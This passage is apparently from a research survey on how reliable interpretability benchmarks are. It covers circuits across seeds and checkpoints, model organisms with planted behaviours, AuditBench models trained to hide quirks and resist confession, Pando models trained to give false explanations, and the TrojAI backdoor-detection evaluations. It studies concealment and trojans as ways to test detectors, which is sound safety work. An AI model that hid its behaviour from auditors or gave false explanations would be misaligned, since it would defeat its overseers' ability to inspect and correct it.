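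In the 160M model, head 6 in layer 4 began to copy the correct name in the indirect object identification (IOI) task after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences (such as "Friday" after "Thursday") lost this behaviour just as a head six layers later gained it. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed.

The overall algorithm for IOI also stayed the same. Early heads detect the repeated name, middle heads steer attention away from it, and final heads copy the other name or suppress the repeated one. Tigges and colleagues tested each step by disabling the heads expected to perform it and dividing the damage by the damage from disabling everything that could affect that step. The expected heads generally accounted for over half of the damage, and the final heads for over 70%. These shares stayed steady as individual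 heads joined and left the circuit.

Tigges and colleagues had one run per model size, so their study varies the checkpoint and the size but not the seed. Agreement between two checkpoints from the same run is weaker evidence than agreement between seeds, because the checkpoints share part of their training history. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Even on IOI, the 160M model's circuit lacked a type of head that the larger models used to detect repeated names.

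The changes within a run matter more for benchmarks. At every checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues identified the relevant heads again by testing what each head did. A list made at 4 billion tokens would have been partly wrong by 30 billion.

A new seed should cause even more trouble for a fixed list of heads because, as Trott points out, head numbers within a layer are arbitrary. If a single head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small does some job, and a retrained variant also has exactly one such head in layer 9, the old head number would have only a 1 in 12 chance of being right. A variant might also use a different layer for that job.

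A method tied to fixed layers or heads should transfer worse than one that searches for components by their function. A rule based on relative depth, such as "read from the middle layers", should fall somewhere in between. These are only inferences, because Trott and Tigges et al. studied how model components vary and did not measure how much any method's score falls on a new seed.

Most of the circuit methods in MIB already search each model they are given, estimating the effect of each connection. Their larger risk is probably a threshold or patching rule that suits only one checkpoint. MIB's baselines for locating the causal variable in IOI are at greater risk of overfitting to one checkpoint, because they look only at attention heads from the published analysis of GPT-2 Small.

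Searching for a head by its function works only if the definition of that function also transfers to the new model. In GPT-2 Small, copy-suppression heads hurt performance on IOI by lowering the score of the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia, these heads help by lowering the score of the wrong name. A search for heads that hurt performance would miss them in Pythia, but a search based on which words the heads suppress might find them. The two model families have different training recipes, so this example doesn't show that changing the seed alone would cause the same problem.

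### Neurons and algorithms

Single neurons seldom recur. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared the retrained GPT-2 models from Karamcheti and colleagues, five seeds at each of two sizes. For every neuron in one model, they looked for the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. Some correlation will arise by chance when a model has tens of thousands of candidates. To allow for this, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and calculated

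excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match − best match after mixing)

In one GPT-2 medium model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer such neurons, but say this is an open question. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small and had 1.3%. The researchers also acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary.

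The neurons above the threshold, called universal neurons, were usually easy to interpret. Many respond to a single word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet had at least one neuron that responds mainly to that letter. Their closest matches tended to be at a similar depth in the other models. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the scores of a group of related words became more common from about halfway through the network, and neurons that lower such scores became much more common near the end. A neuron's depth therefore seems to carry over between seeds better than its index number does.

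A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), traced these neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early, and over 80% remained universal at later checkpoints. Although they are few, disabling them significantly worsened the models' predictions.

Two models could hold the same information in different combinations of neurons, much as SAEs from different seeds divide up the same subspace differently. The low percentages therefore don't prove that the other neurons compute something different in each model. But an explanation that lists neuron numbers will rarely apply to a retrained variant. Biderman and colleagues argue that a claim such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level of description if the neurons involved keep changing.

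A more abstract description may not carry over either, because networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studied small networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2. Some networks learned the Clock algorithm, which represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. Eight is 240° and six is 180°, which add up to 420°. This is a full turn plus 60°, which is two o'clock. Others learned the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two numbers' points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer.

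The seed is not the main cause of this difference. Networks switched abruptly from one algorithm to the other as the researchers varied network width and attention strength, which are both part of the recipe. Near the switching point, the seed might determine which algorithm a network learns, but that would need a separate test.

The two algorithms may also be more similar than they first appeared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several groups with different spacings together identify it. In a Pizza network that adds modulo 59, for example, neurons in one group responded to about every fourth number.

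Whether a Clock network and a Pizza network work in the same way depends on how abstractly we describe them. If a benchmark tests a method on both, its designers have to decide in advance how much detail a correct explanation needs. Otherwise the same answer could count as right or wrong on either network.

### Comparing methods across seeds

*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) trained models that differed only in their seeds and compared their explanations using three interpretability methods, including attention weights and LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it. The explanations differed from seed to seed with all three methods.

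*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) introduced ALTI, which scores how much each input token contributes to a model's output, and compared it with gradient-based methods on ten of the MultiBERTs models. ALTI's explanations were more similar across the ten models than those of the gradient-based methods, both in which tokens ranked highest and in the overall ranking of tokens. The researchers took this as a sign that ALTI is more robust.

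Agreement across seeds is weak evidence that a method is accurate. A method that always marked the first quarter of the sentence as important would agree with itself perfectly on every seed while explaining nothing. The test also assumes that the retrained models work in the same way and so should get the same explanation, but they can differ in ways that ordinary test scores don't show. *Interpretability Creationism*, a blog post by Naomi Saphra, describes text classifiers that fell into distinct clusters depending on the seed, and the clusters generalised differently to new inputs. A method that gave the same explanation for every cluster would have missed that difference. Using only two or three seeds is also risky, because the resulting models could all fall in the same cluster.

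Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, built an early benchmark for measures of representation similarity and did not rely on agreement alone. These measures compare the activations of two layers, in the same network or different ones, and return a single distance. The paper tested three main measures. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) checks whether the same pairs of inputs have similar activations in both layers. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds combinations of neurons in one layer that correlate with combinations in the other. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap.

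Two simple tests exposed weaknesses in the popular measures. The first compared copies of BERT trained from different seeds. According to PWCCA, layer 7 in one copy was further from layer 7 in the other than from any other layer in its own network, so changing the seed affected the measure more than moving to any other layer. Yet classifiers trained on the activations showed that depth affects accuracy strongly and the seed only weakly.

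In the second test, Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's principal components, the directions in which its activations vary, starting with the smallest. They recorded when the distance between the original and damaged layers exceeded the typical distance between two seeds. For the last layer of BERT, this happened after they had deleted about 55% of the components when they measured distance with PWCCA, about 85% with Procrustes, and only after 97% with CKA. With 97% deleted, the accuracy of a classifier predicting sentiment from the layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

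*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that the pattern of CKA similarity between a language model's layers had a correlation above 0.99 across three seeds. The models could still differ in many smaller components, because CKA mostly reflects the largest ones.

The full benchmark contained 30,480 examples. For each set of layers or models, Ding and colleagues measured some behaviour, such as accuracy on a difficult test, and chose the best performer as a reference. They checked whether the layers or models that behaved less like the reference were also further from it according to the measures. The table gives the rank correlations for five of the language tests, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

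| What varies | Behaviour to predict | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed and layer | Accuracy of a classifier on the activations | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Training seed and deleted components | Accuracy of a classifier on the activations | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Training and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
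| Training and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

PWCCA came last when the layer varied but first when the components or the fine-tuning seed varied, so a benchmark with only one of these tests would have given a misleading ranking. Procrustes, an older measure that recent work had often overlooked, was the most consistent. All three did badly on the tests in the last two rows, which Ding and colleagues offer as a challenge for future measures.

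The third row also shows a problem with the first simple test, which counted any strong reaction to the seed as a fault. The 100 models in that row started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the seed for fine-tuning, the later training on a specific task. They performed about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. PWCCA's sensitivity to the seed therefore partly reflected real differences in behaviour.

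The number of models can overstate the amount of independent evidence. The 100 models in the last two rows come from combining ten training seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. Models that share a training seed resemble each other, and Ding and colleagues warn that significance tests that assume independent models are strictly invalid here.

Ding and colleagues show that a benchmark can vary the seed instead of fixing it. However, they compared the measures in their standard forms and did not tune any of them on one seed before testing it on others. Their benchmark therefore reveals weaknesses in the measures themselves but can't show how much a developer gains by tuning a measure to one checkpoint.

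### The missing ranking experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment that tunes several interpretability methods on one checkpoint and then ranks them again on retrained variants, although one could exist in an appendix or under another name. Such an experiment would directly measure t, the standard deviation of the method-by-checkpoint interaction.

Most of the materials are available. For IOI, researchers could use the ten 160M and ten 410M Pythia models. The smaller sizes probably won't work for this task because Tigges and colleagues found that the original 70M model doesn't learn it. Faithfulness can serve as the score because it doesn't require a known circuit.

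Suppose each method has 20 possible settings. The researchers run every setting on all ten 160M models, which takes 200 runs per method. For each model, they pick the setting that scores best on one set of sentences. They then use a second set to compare that setting's score on the same model with its average score on the other nine, so a gap can't come from tuning to particular sentences. Some models will be easier to explain than others, but this cancels when we average the ten gaps, because each model is used once for tuning and nine times for comparison.

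The average gap measures overfitting to a checkpoint. In the earlier invented example with 20 equally good settings, it would be about 0.037. A gap close to zero would mean that tuning on one checkpoint does little harm for models with the same recipe.

The same runs would show how often the best method on one model is also the best on the other nine. With ten models, they would also give an estimate of t with a standard error of roughly a quarter of its value, which is precise enough to distinguish 0.03 from 0.003.

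A small extension would test the inference about fixed heads. On each new model, the researchers could compare the finished circuit from the first model, with its head numbers unchanged, to a circuit found by rerunning the method with the same settings. If the inference is right, the finished circuit should do much worse. Retuning the method on each new model would then show how much of any remaining loss comes from the settings.

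With the 410M models, the researchers would need to decide how to handle the two outliers before seeing the scores. Otherwise, they could change the ranking by choosing which models to drop.

It's hard to predict the result. The strong similarities in timing and overall algorithm suggest that a method that searches by function could do about equally well on every seed. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gives this some support, since reshuffling the training data of models with planted behaviours barely changed their interpretability scores. But the method's thresholds might still suit one seed better than another, which could change the ranking of closely matched methods.

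The experiment would measure the effect of a deliberate search over known settings, but not how much years of work on OpenAI's GPT-2 small have shaped current methods. The obvious models for studying that influence are the five retrained versions of GPT-2 small that Gurnee and colleagues studied. They replicate OpenAI's training recipe but may not match it exactly, so if a method developed on the original did worse on all five, the cause could be a difference in the recipe instead of overfitting. Running an untuned method alongside it, as suggested earlier, would help to distinguish between these causes.

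## Training the same behaviour into a model in different ways

Researchers can also change a model's training recipe and see how a method's score changes. They usually do this with model organisms, which are models trained to show a known behaviour so that researchers can test whether an interpretability method finds it. Most model organisms start from a finished language model, so making one takes far less compute than training from scratch. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), most took about half an hour to train on a single graphics processor.

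### Three behaviours and seven training methods

Szablewski and colleagues chose three harmless behaviours. CakeBake models give bad baking advice based on eight false facts, for example that a cake needs a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. ItalianFood models favour Italian dishes when someone asks about food. MilitarySubmarine models bring up submarines in conversations about military subjects.

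The researchers used three training objectives. Transcript distillation (TD) trains the model to imitate example conversations that show the behaviour. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains it on news articles, advertisements and other documents that convey the behaviour indirectly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer an answer that shows the behaviour over another answer to the same question. The researchers applied each objective to a finished model, with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, for a total of six methods.

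The seventh method, integrated DPO, plants the behaviour during the model's original training. This was possible with OLMo 2 1B because its training data are public. The researchers took the 378,301 preference pairs from its original DPO stage, changed or added some to show the behaviour (under 2.5% of the total), and reran the stage. Google hasn't released the training data for Gemma 3 1B, the other base model, so the researchers added a DPO stage to the finished model and planted the behaviour there.

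Training each of three behaviours into two base models with each of seven methods gives 42 models. Another 14 come from repeating the CakeBake training on OLMo with the data in a different order, and five from repeating the MilitarySubmarine training with newly generated data, for a total of 61.

A model that shows its behaviour more often may be easier to catch, however it was trained. The researchers therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They measured this on 435 relevant prompts, using a language model as judge. The behaviour appeared in roughly 29% of responses for CakeBake, 12% for ItalianFood and 76% for MilitarySubmarine. Nearly every model was within six percentage points of its integrated DPO counterpart. On unrelated prompts, the behaviour appeared in 0.14% of responses on average.

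The researchers also checked whether a language model could guess the behaviour from ordinary answers alone. It often succeeded with the OLMo MilitarySubmarine models trained with SDF, so they excluded all SDF models with that behaviour from the main results. They acknowledge that the remaining models may still differ in ways these checks don't capture.

### Four ways to look for the behaviour

In the main results, all four interpretability methods start by subtracting the activations of a reference model, which doesn't have the behaviour, from those of the model organism.

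An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The researchers gave it activation differences from 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour and collected its descriptions. Another language model, the investigator, read 250 descriptions at a time and guessed what the training had added. A third language model then judged whether the guess matched the true behaviour, once on the general topic and once on the details. Oracle accuracy is the percentage of these judgements that were positive, taken from the better of two layers.

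Activation steering adds the average difference to the model's activations while it answers unrelated prompts. If the difference represents submarines, the model might put a submarine in a bedtime story. The investigator compares the steered answers with unsteered ones and guesses the behaviour. A judge then rates the guess from 1 to 5.

The logit lens converts the average difference directly into probabilities for words. A judge who knows the behaviour marks which of the 100 most probable words relate to it, and the score is the combined probability of the marked words. The Jacobian lens works the same way but first corrects for how the model's representations change between layers. A high score on either lens means the information is present, but someone who, unlike the judge, didn't know what to look for might miss it.

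### How much the training method matters

The table gives logit lens scores for the OLMo models, using the best of three layers. A dash marks the excluded models.

| Training method | CakeBake | ItalianFood | MilitarySubmarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| TD, mixed | 0.01% | 0.10% | 16.2% |
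| TD, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| SDF, mixed | 2.1% | 0.12% | – |
| SDF, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.04% | – |

For MilitarySubmarine, the unmixed TD model scores 20 times as high as the integrated DPO model, although it mentions submarines slightly less often. SDF gives the highest scores for CakeBake but some of the lowest for ItalianFood.

The small values don't support a detailed ranking. Szablewski and colleagues estimated the noise by applying the judge for one behaviour to models with a different behaviour, and many logit lens scores were no higher than that estimate. These include every ItalianFood score from the middle layer, the layer the 2.4% comes from.

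Integrated DPO had the lowest or second-lowest activation oracle and steering scores for almost every behaviour on both base models. The rankings of the other training methods rarely carried over from one behaviour to another. Changing the base model affected the ranking little for ItalianFood but substantially for CakeBake. When the researchers generated new training data for MilitarySubmarine, the logit lens and steering scores generally fell, and the ranking of the training methods changed again.

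The best layer to steer also depended on the behaviour. Steering worked considerably better in the middle layer for ItalianFood but in later layers for MilitarySubmarine. A developer who chose the layer using only ItalianFood models would have picked a poor layer for MilitarySubmarine, even with the same base model.

Access to a reference model can matter more than the training method. When the logit lens is applied to the unmixed TD model's activations without subtracting anything, its MilitarySubmarine score falls from 68.7% to about 0.02%. For ItalianFood, activation oracles' scores varied widely across variants with a reference model but were roughly the same without one.

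These results compare training methods. They don't show which interpretability method would win on each model, as a benchmark would, because the study scores the interpretability methods on different scales (accuracy, a rating from 1 to 5 and a probability). But which variants are easiest to interpret depends on the interpretability method, so a benchmark with one variant per behaviour could favour a method simply because of how the benchmark's designers trained that variant.

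### Students that learn from a teacher's answers

Szablewski and colleagues also trained behaviours into models by distillation, in which a clean student model learns to imitate answers written by a teacher model that already has the behaviour. Each student had a different base model from its teacher. This avoids subliminal learning, in which a student with the same base model as its teacher picks up the teacher's traits even from seemingly unrelated data.

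For each combination of behaviour and base model, the researchers used eight teachers: the seven trained variants and an ordinary model given written instructions to show the behaviour. Each teacher taught two students, one with unrelated data mixed in and one without, for a total of 96. The researchers report results for 87 students, after excluding eight whose teachers they had already excluded and one that wrote incoherent text.

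At matched rates of behaviour, oracle accuracy averaged 41.1% on the trained models and 16.3% on the 75 remaining students with trained teachers. The students' average was lower for every behaviour and base model, by 5.3 to 55.0 percentage points. The students' average also depended on the teacher's training objective.

| Teacher's training objective | Students | Average oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|
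| DPO, including integrated DPO | 36 | 5.6% |
| TD | 24 | 28.9% |
| SDF | 15 | 21.7% |

Almost half of these students had DPO teachers, which lowers the overall average. That average would be 18.7% if the three objectives counted equally, which is still less than half the average for trained models.

All 75 students were trained with TD, so the fivefold difference between the first two rows must come from the teachers' answers. A benchmark that recorded only a model's own training objective would put all the students in the same category.

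Oracle accuracy averaged 10.8% for the integrated DPO models and 6.0% for students of ordinary DPO teachers. Distillation can therefore produce models that are at least as hard to interpret as those from integrated training, with much less compute.

The researchers suggest that the trained models may be easier to interpret partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary way of answering, so it doesn't pick up that style. But oracles also did well on many students whose teachers had only been given written instructions and had never been trained on the unnatural data. This comparison is unclear because these students showed the behaviour more often on unrelated prompts, up to 3.2% of the time, and some revealed it in ordinary answers.

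### What happened when only the data order changed

Szablewski and colleagues trained each of the seven OLMo CakeBake variants two more times with the same data in a new order. For almost every variant, the oracle, logit lens and steering scores barely changed across the three runs. In the few exceptions, the scores varied much less between runs than between training methods.

This is evidence against relying on new seeds to expose overfitting. If every method's score stays nearly the same when the seed changes, the method-by-checkpoint interaction in the earlier formula must also be small across those seeds. A method that happened to suit the first CakeBake model would probably suit the reshuffled ones too, so testing on them would add little. Changing the training objective or the base model looks like a much harder test, at least for model organisms.

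However, the replication covers only one behaviour, CakeBake, with three data orders, and CakeBake is generally hard for these methods to find. Scores near the bottom can't fall much further, so some of the apparent stability may only mean that the methods failed every time. Szablewski and colleagues mention this limit and say they didn't have the resources to repeat the experiment with the other behaviours.

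The reshuffled models also started from the same weights as the originals. The unmixed DPO model, for example, was trained on only 2,688 examples, so it had little opportunity to diverge. A model retrained from scratch with a new seed can start from different weights and ends up with different heads performing the same functions, so we can't infer from the CakeBake result how well a method would transfer to such a model.

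Models fine-tuned from the same weights can still differ. For example, Ding and colleagues' BERT models with different fine-tuning seeds varied widely in how well they handled misleading sentence pairs. A new fine-tuning seed can therefore be a strong test for some properties and a weak one for others.

Finally, the variation was small compared with the very large differences between training methods, but it may still have been large enough to change the order of two interpretability methods with nearly equal scores.

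### Why narrow fine-tuning leaves traces

Most model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on data about a single behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this often changes the model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the behaviour. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated texts and, for each of the first five token positions j, calculated

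δ_j = average over texts of (h_j of the fine-tuned model − h_j of the original model)

where h_j is the activation at position j in the middle layer. They converted δ_j into words, using the logit lens and a similar technique called Patchscope, and also used it for steering.

The study covered 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, some hid a secret word, and one had learned to favour cats from training on lists of numbers. For a Gemma model that had learned false facts about cakes, the most probable words included "Culinary" and "masterful". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it described a method for baking cakes.

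They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which also questioned the models. This agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only ask questions, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Minder and colleagues think this happens because all the fine-tuning examples have something in common. If every document is about cakes, a constant shift towards cakes helps the model predict all of them, and the training data contain nothing that the shift makes harder to predict. When they removed the shift, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text, as expected if this explanation is right.

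They suspect that this is a form of overfitting by the model to its training data. That differs from a method overfitting to a checkpoint, but could lead to it. A developer who tests a method only on such models may end up with one that mainly detects the constant shift. The method could then fail on a model that acquired the same behaviour during ordinary training. Held-out models wouldn't expose this problem if they were also made by narrow fine-tuning, because the method would do well on them even with new seeds or new behaviours.

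The two studies disagree about how much it helps to mix unrelated data into the fine-tuning set. Minder and colleagues found that it mostly removed the shift, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. According to Szablewski and colleagues, Minder and colleagues needed only one unrelated example for every ten about the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of the two kinds of data, but in eight comparisons on OLMo, oracle accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four.

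One possible reason is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour constant. If mixing weakens a behaviour, that may account for part of the fall in interpretability. Restoring the behaviour's strength can also require more training. On CakeBake, the mixed DPO model saw about 6,750 examples of the behaviour, compared with 2,688 for the unmixed one, and the extra examples could have brought back some of the traces. But the two TD models saw similar numbers of CakeBake examples, so extra training can't be the whole explanation. The unrelated data may also have been less varied than intended, because about 36% of the dataset used with DPO and TD was duplicates.

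Mixing had inconsistent effects on the distilled students too. It lowered oracle accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on average for students of TD teachers, raised it by 9.8 points for those of SDF teachers, and made little difference for those of DPO teachers. Benchmark designers therefore can't assume that a mixed model is a harder test.

### A larger model and an active investigator

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, varied the training method on a much larger model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained four models for each, 56 in total. They used either TD or SDF to plant the behaviour, then one of two methods to stop the model from confessing to it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate answers that reveal nothing. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation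 (KTO) also uses confessions as examples of what to avoid.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model, using chat alone or chat plus one tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and there were 16 runs for each model and tool. Five of the tools were white-box, meaning they read or changed the model's activations. The table shows how much these five changed the success rate on average, compared with chat alone.

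| Method of planting | Training against confession | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| SDF | SFT | +6.7 percentage points |
| TD | SFT | Less than 1 point |
| SDF | KTO | −3.5 points |
| TD | KTO | −3.8 points |

A benchmark containing only models from the first row would have shown that white-box tools help, while one containing only KTO models would have shown that they lower the success rate. This is close to the ranking reversal that a single-recipe benchmark can't detect, although the evidence that the tools do harm is weak. Each success rate for chat alone comes from 224 runs, so its standard error could be as high as three percentage points. The white-box average is also lowered by one tool, steering the model towards honesty, which did badly overall (22.3%, compared with 35.5% for chat alone). Still, there is no sign that the benefit in the first row extends to the other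 recipes.

The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the target, and didn't use activations. The most successful one left out the chat format and had the target continue pieces of text, which raised the overall success rate to 58.0%. But most of this gain came from SDF models. On models trained with TD and KTO, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

Sheshadri and colleagues chose the settings for their tools using 12 SFT models that covered six behaviours. They tried nine steering strengths, 11 thresholds for filtering SAE features and 15 for the logit lens. The final results cover all 56 models, including those 12. The white-box tools did worse relative to chat on KTO models. This could be because the settings were overfitted to the SFT models, or because KTO is better at hiding the evidence. Comparing the 12 development models with the other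 16 SFT models would help to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers don't report this comparison.

One of the paper's main examples of a helpful tool comes from an SDF model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with SAE features and in only 1 of 16 with chat alone. However, that model was one of the 12 used to choose the settings, including the SAE threshold. The improvement may be real, but we can't tell from it how well the tool would work on a model that wasn't used to choose the settings.

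A training recipe can give many models the same flaw. In the first version of the KTO data, an average of 11.2% of the training pairs mistakenly used a message from the user as the correct response, and the KTO models learned to invent the user's next message after finishing their own. A scan found this in 20.3% of sampled transcripts, and nearly all of those came from KTO models. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Otherwise, every KTO model in the benchmark could have had the same artificial quirk.

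Unlike Szablewski and colleagues, they didn't match how strongly each variant showed its behaviour, so some of the difference between recipes may be a difference in strength.

### Many rules with one recipe

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) varied what the models learned much more than how they learned it. The team fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model follows a randomly drawn decision tree that uses only one to four of the ten. A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give false explanations that mention only irrelevant information, and the rest learned no explanations.

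For each studied model, a language model receives ten of that model's decisions and the output of one interpretability method, and writes a rule. Another language model uses the rule to predict the studied model's decisions on 90 new inputs. Every method works with the same ten decisions, and the baseline is a prediction from those decisions alone, which makes the comparison fairer.

When the models' explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box method. When explanations were missing or false, gradient-based methods, which estimate how much each piece of information affects the decision, raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. A related method called relevance patching helped most. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

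Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason by measuring what determines each method's scores. Gradient scores depended mostly on whether a piece of information affected the decision. The other methods' scores depended mostly on which piece of information it was and what value it had, regardless of the rule the model had learned.

With 240 models for each type of explanation, a method can't gain much from happening to suit one model. If the interaction between individual models had a standard deviation of 0.03, as in the earlier invented example, averaging over 240 would reduce it to about 0.002. But averaging doesn't remove the effects of anything the models have in common, and they all share a base model and nearly the same recipe. The SAEs also all come from the public Gemma Scope collection, so any weakness in them affects the results for all 720 models. As in InterpBench, each model has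 its own rule, so the effects of the rule and the weights are hard to separate.

An automated search for improvements on the gradient methods ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours and found only modest gains. This may mean that a benchmark with so many models is hard to overfit, or that the available methods can't do much better on this task.

The table compares the three collections.

| Collection | Models | Main differences between models | What they share | Most successful methods |
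|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Model Organism Lottery* | 61 trained models and 96 students | Behaviour, training method, source of data, base model | Small base models with about 1 billion weights | Not directly comparable |
| *AuditBench* | 56 | Behaviour, method of planting, training against confession | Llama 3.3 70B as the base model | Automatically written prompts |
| *Pando* | 720 | Decision rule, type of explanation | Gemma 2 2B and most of the recipe | Gradients, if explanations are absent or false |

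The logit lens was of little use in AuditBench and Pando, but Minder and colleagues got informative results with it, probably because they subtracted the original model's activations, which neither benchmark did. This subtraction can turn almost no signal into a clear one, as in the MilitarySubmarine scores.

All three teams published their models. Pando hides most of a model's decisions while testing a method, and AuditBench used only some of its models to choose settings, but neither benchmark keeps any models secret, so a new team could tune its method on every model in these collections before reporting a score.

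## Evaluations that withheld the models

Researchers who study planted backdoors have run evaluations that keep models secret, which none of these three collections does. A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone trains into a network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign classifier whose training data include a few stop signs with yellow squares, labelled as speed limit signs. The classifier reads ordinary stop signs correctly but mistakes those with a yellow square for speed limit signs.

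A backdoor detector is a simple kind of interpretability method that takes a trained network and returns the probability that it contains a backdoor. Competition organisers plant the backdoors themselves, so they know which models contain one and can score detectors on models that the developers have never seen.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

The main example is TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA wanted software that could find backdoors in models before deployment. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which led the testing, ran the evaluation.

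The programme consisted of rounds, each covering one type of task, such as classifying images. For a typical round, NIST trained hundreds of models, put backdoors in about half of them, and divided all the models into a training set, a test set and a holdout set. It released the labelled training models, which teams used to build detectors. Each team packaged its detector as a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs. NIST ran the container on the test models, using a machine with no internet access, and posted the score on a public leaderboard.

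Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so they could still learn about the test models from their scores. NIST therefore kept the holdout models back to check whether repeated submissions had led to overfitting to the test set. It also ran each submission on the training models, to see how much the score dropped on models the team hadn't seen.

NIST didn't send the test models to the teams, because people could have examined them by hand and the programme's goal was automatic detectors. This made the evaluation harder to run, since research code often fails when its authors aren't there to fix it, so NIST provided a separate server where teams could check that their containers ran on a few public models. Official entries also had to include code for retraining the detector on a new set of models, so NIST could test the procedure as well as the finished detector.

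Altogether, NIST trained 19,264 models for TrojAI, ranging from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion weights. The table shows how it divided the models in five of the rounds. A dash means there was no holdout set.

| Round | Training (released) | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
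| Sentiment of texts, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 | – |
| Large language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | – |

NIST released fewer training models over time because it wanted detectors that could adapt to a new kind of model from very few examples. Where it had enough compute, it trained every model from scratch. The early image models each started from a different random seed, so their weights differed much more than if they had all been fine-tuned from the same model.

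At first, the main measure was cross-entropy, which for a single model is

loss = −ln(probability the detector gave to the correct answer)

A detector that always answers 50% has a loss of about 0.69, and a team beat one of the early rounds by getting its average loss below 0.345. Confident mistakes greatly increase the loss. Giving a clean model a 90% probability of having a backdoor produces a loss of 2.3, and giving it 99.9% produces 6.9, although the verdict is the same. Teams responded by spending a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and making the extreme ones more moderate, which improved their scores without making the detectors better at telling the models apart. NIST later made AUROC the main measure. As in InterpBench, it depends only on the ranking, here on how often a model with a backdoor scores higher than a clean one.

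### Scores on released and withheld models

Reese and colleagues looked for overfitting in the image round of February 2021, the fourth in the programme. One team's first detector did badly. Its next three did very well on the released models but badly on both withheld sets. The fifth did worse than those three on the released models but better on the withheld ones, and it was the first to beat the round. A leaderboard that used only released models would have ranked it below those three. Another team's last detector also scored lower on the released models and higher on the withheld ones.

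Several detectors did better on the released models than on the withheld ones. Reese and colleagues graph this gap for three sets of submissions but don't calculate its average, so their results show that overfitting happened but not how large it usually was.

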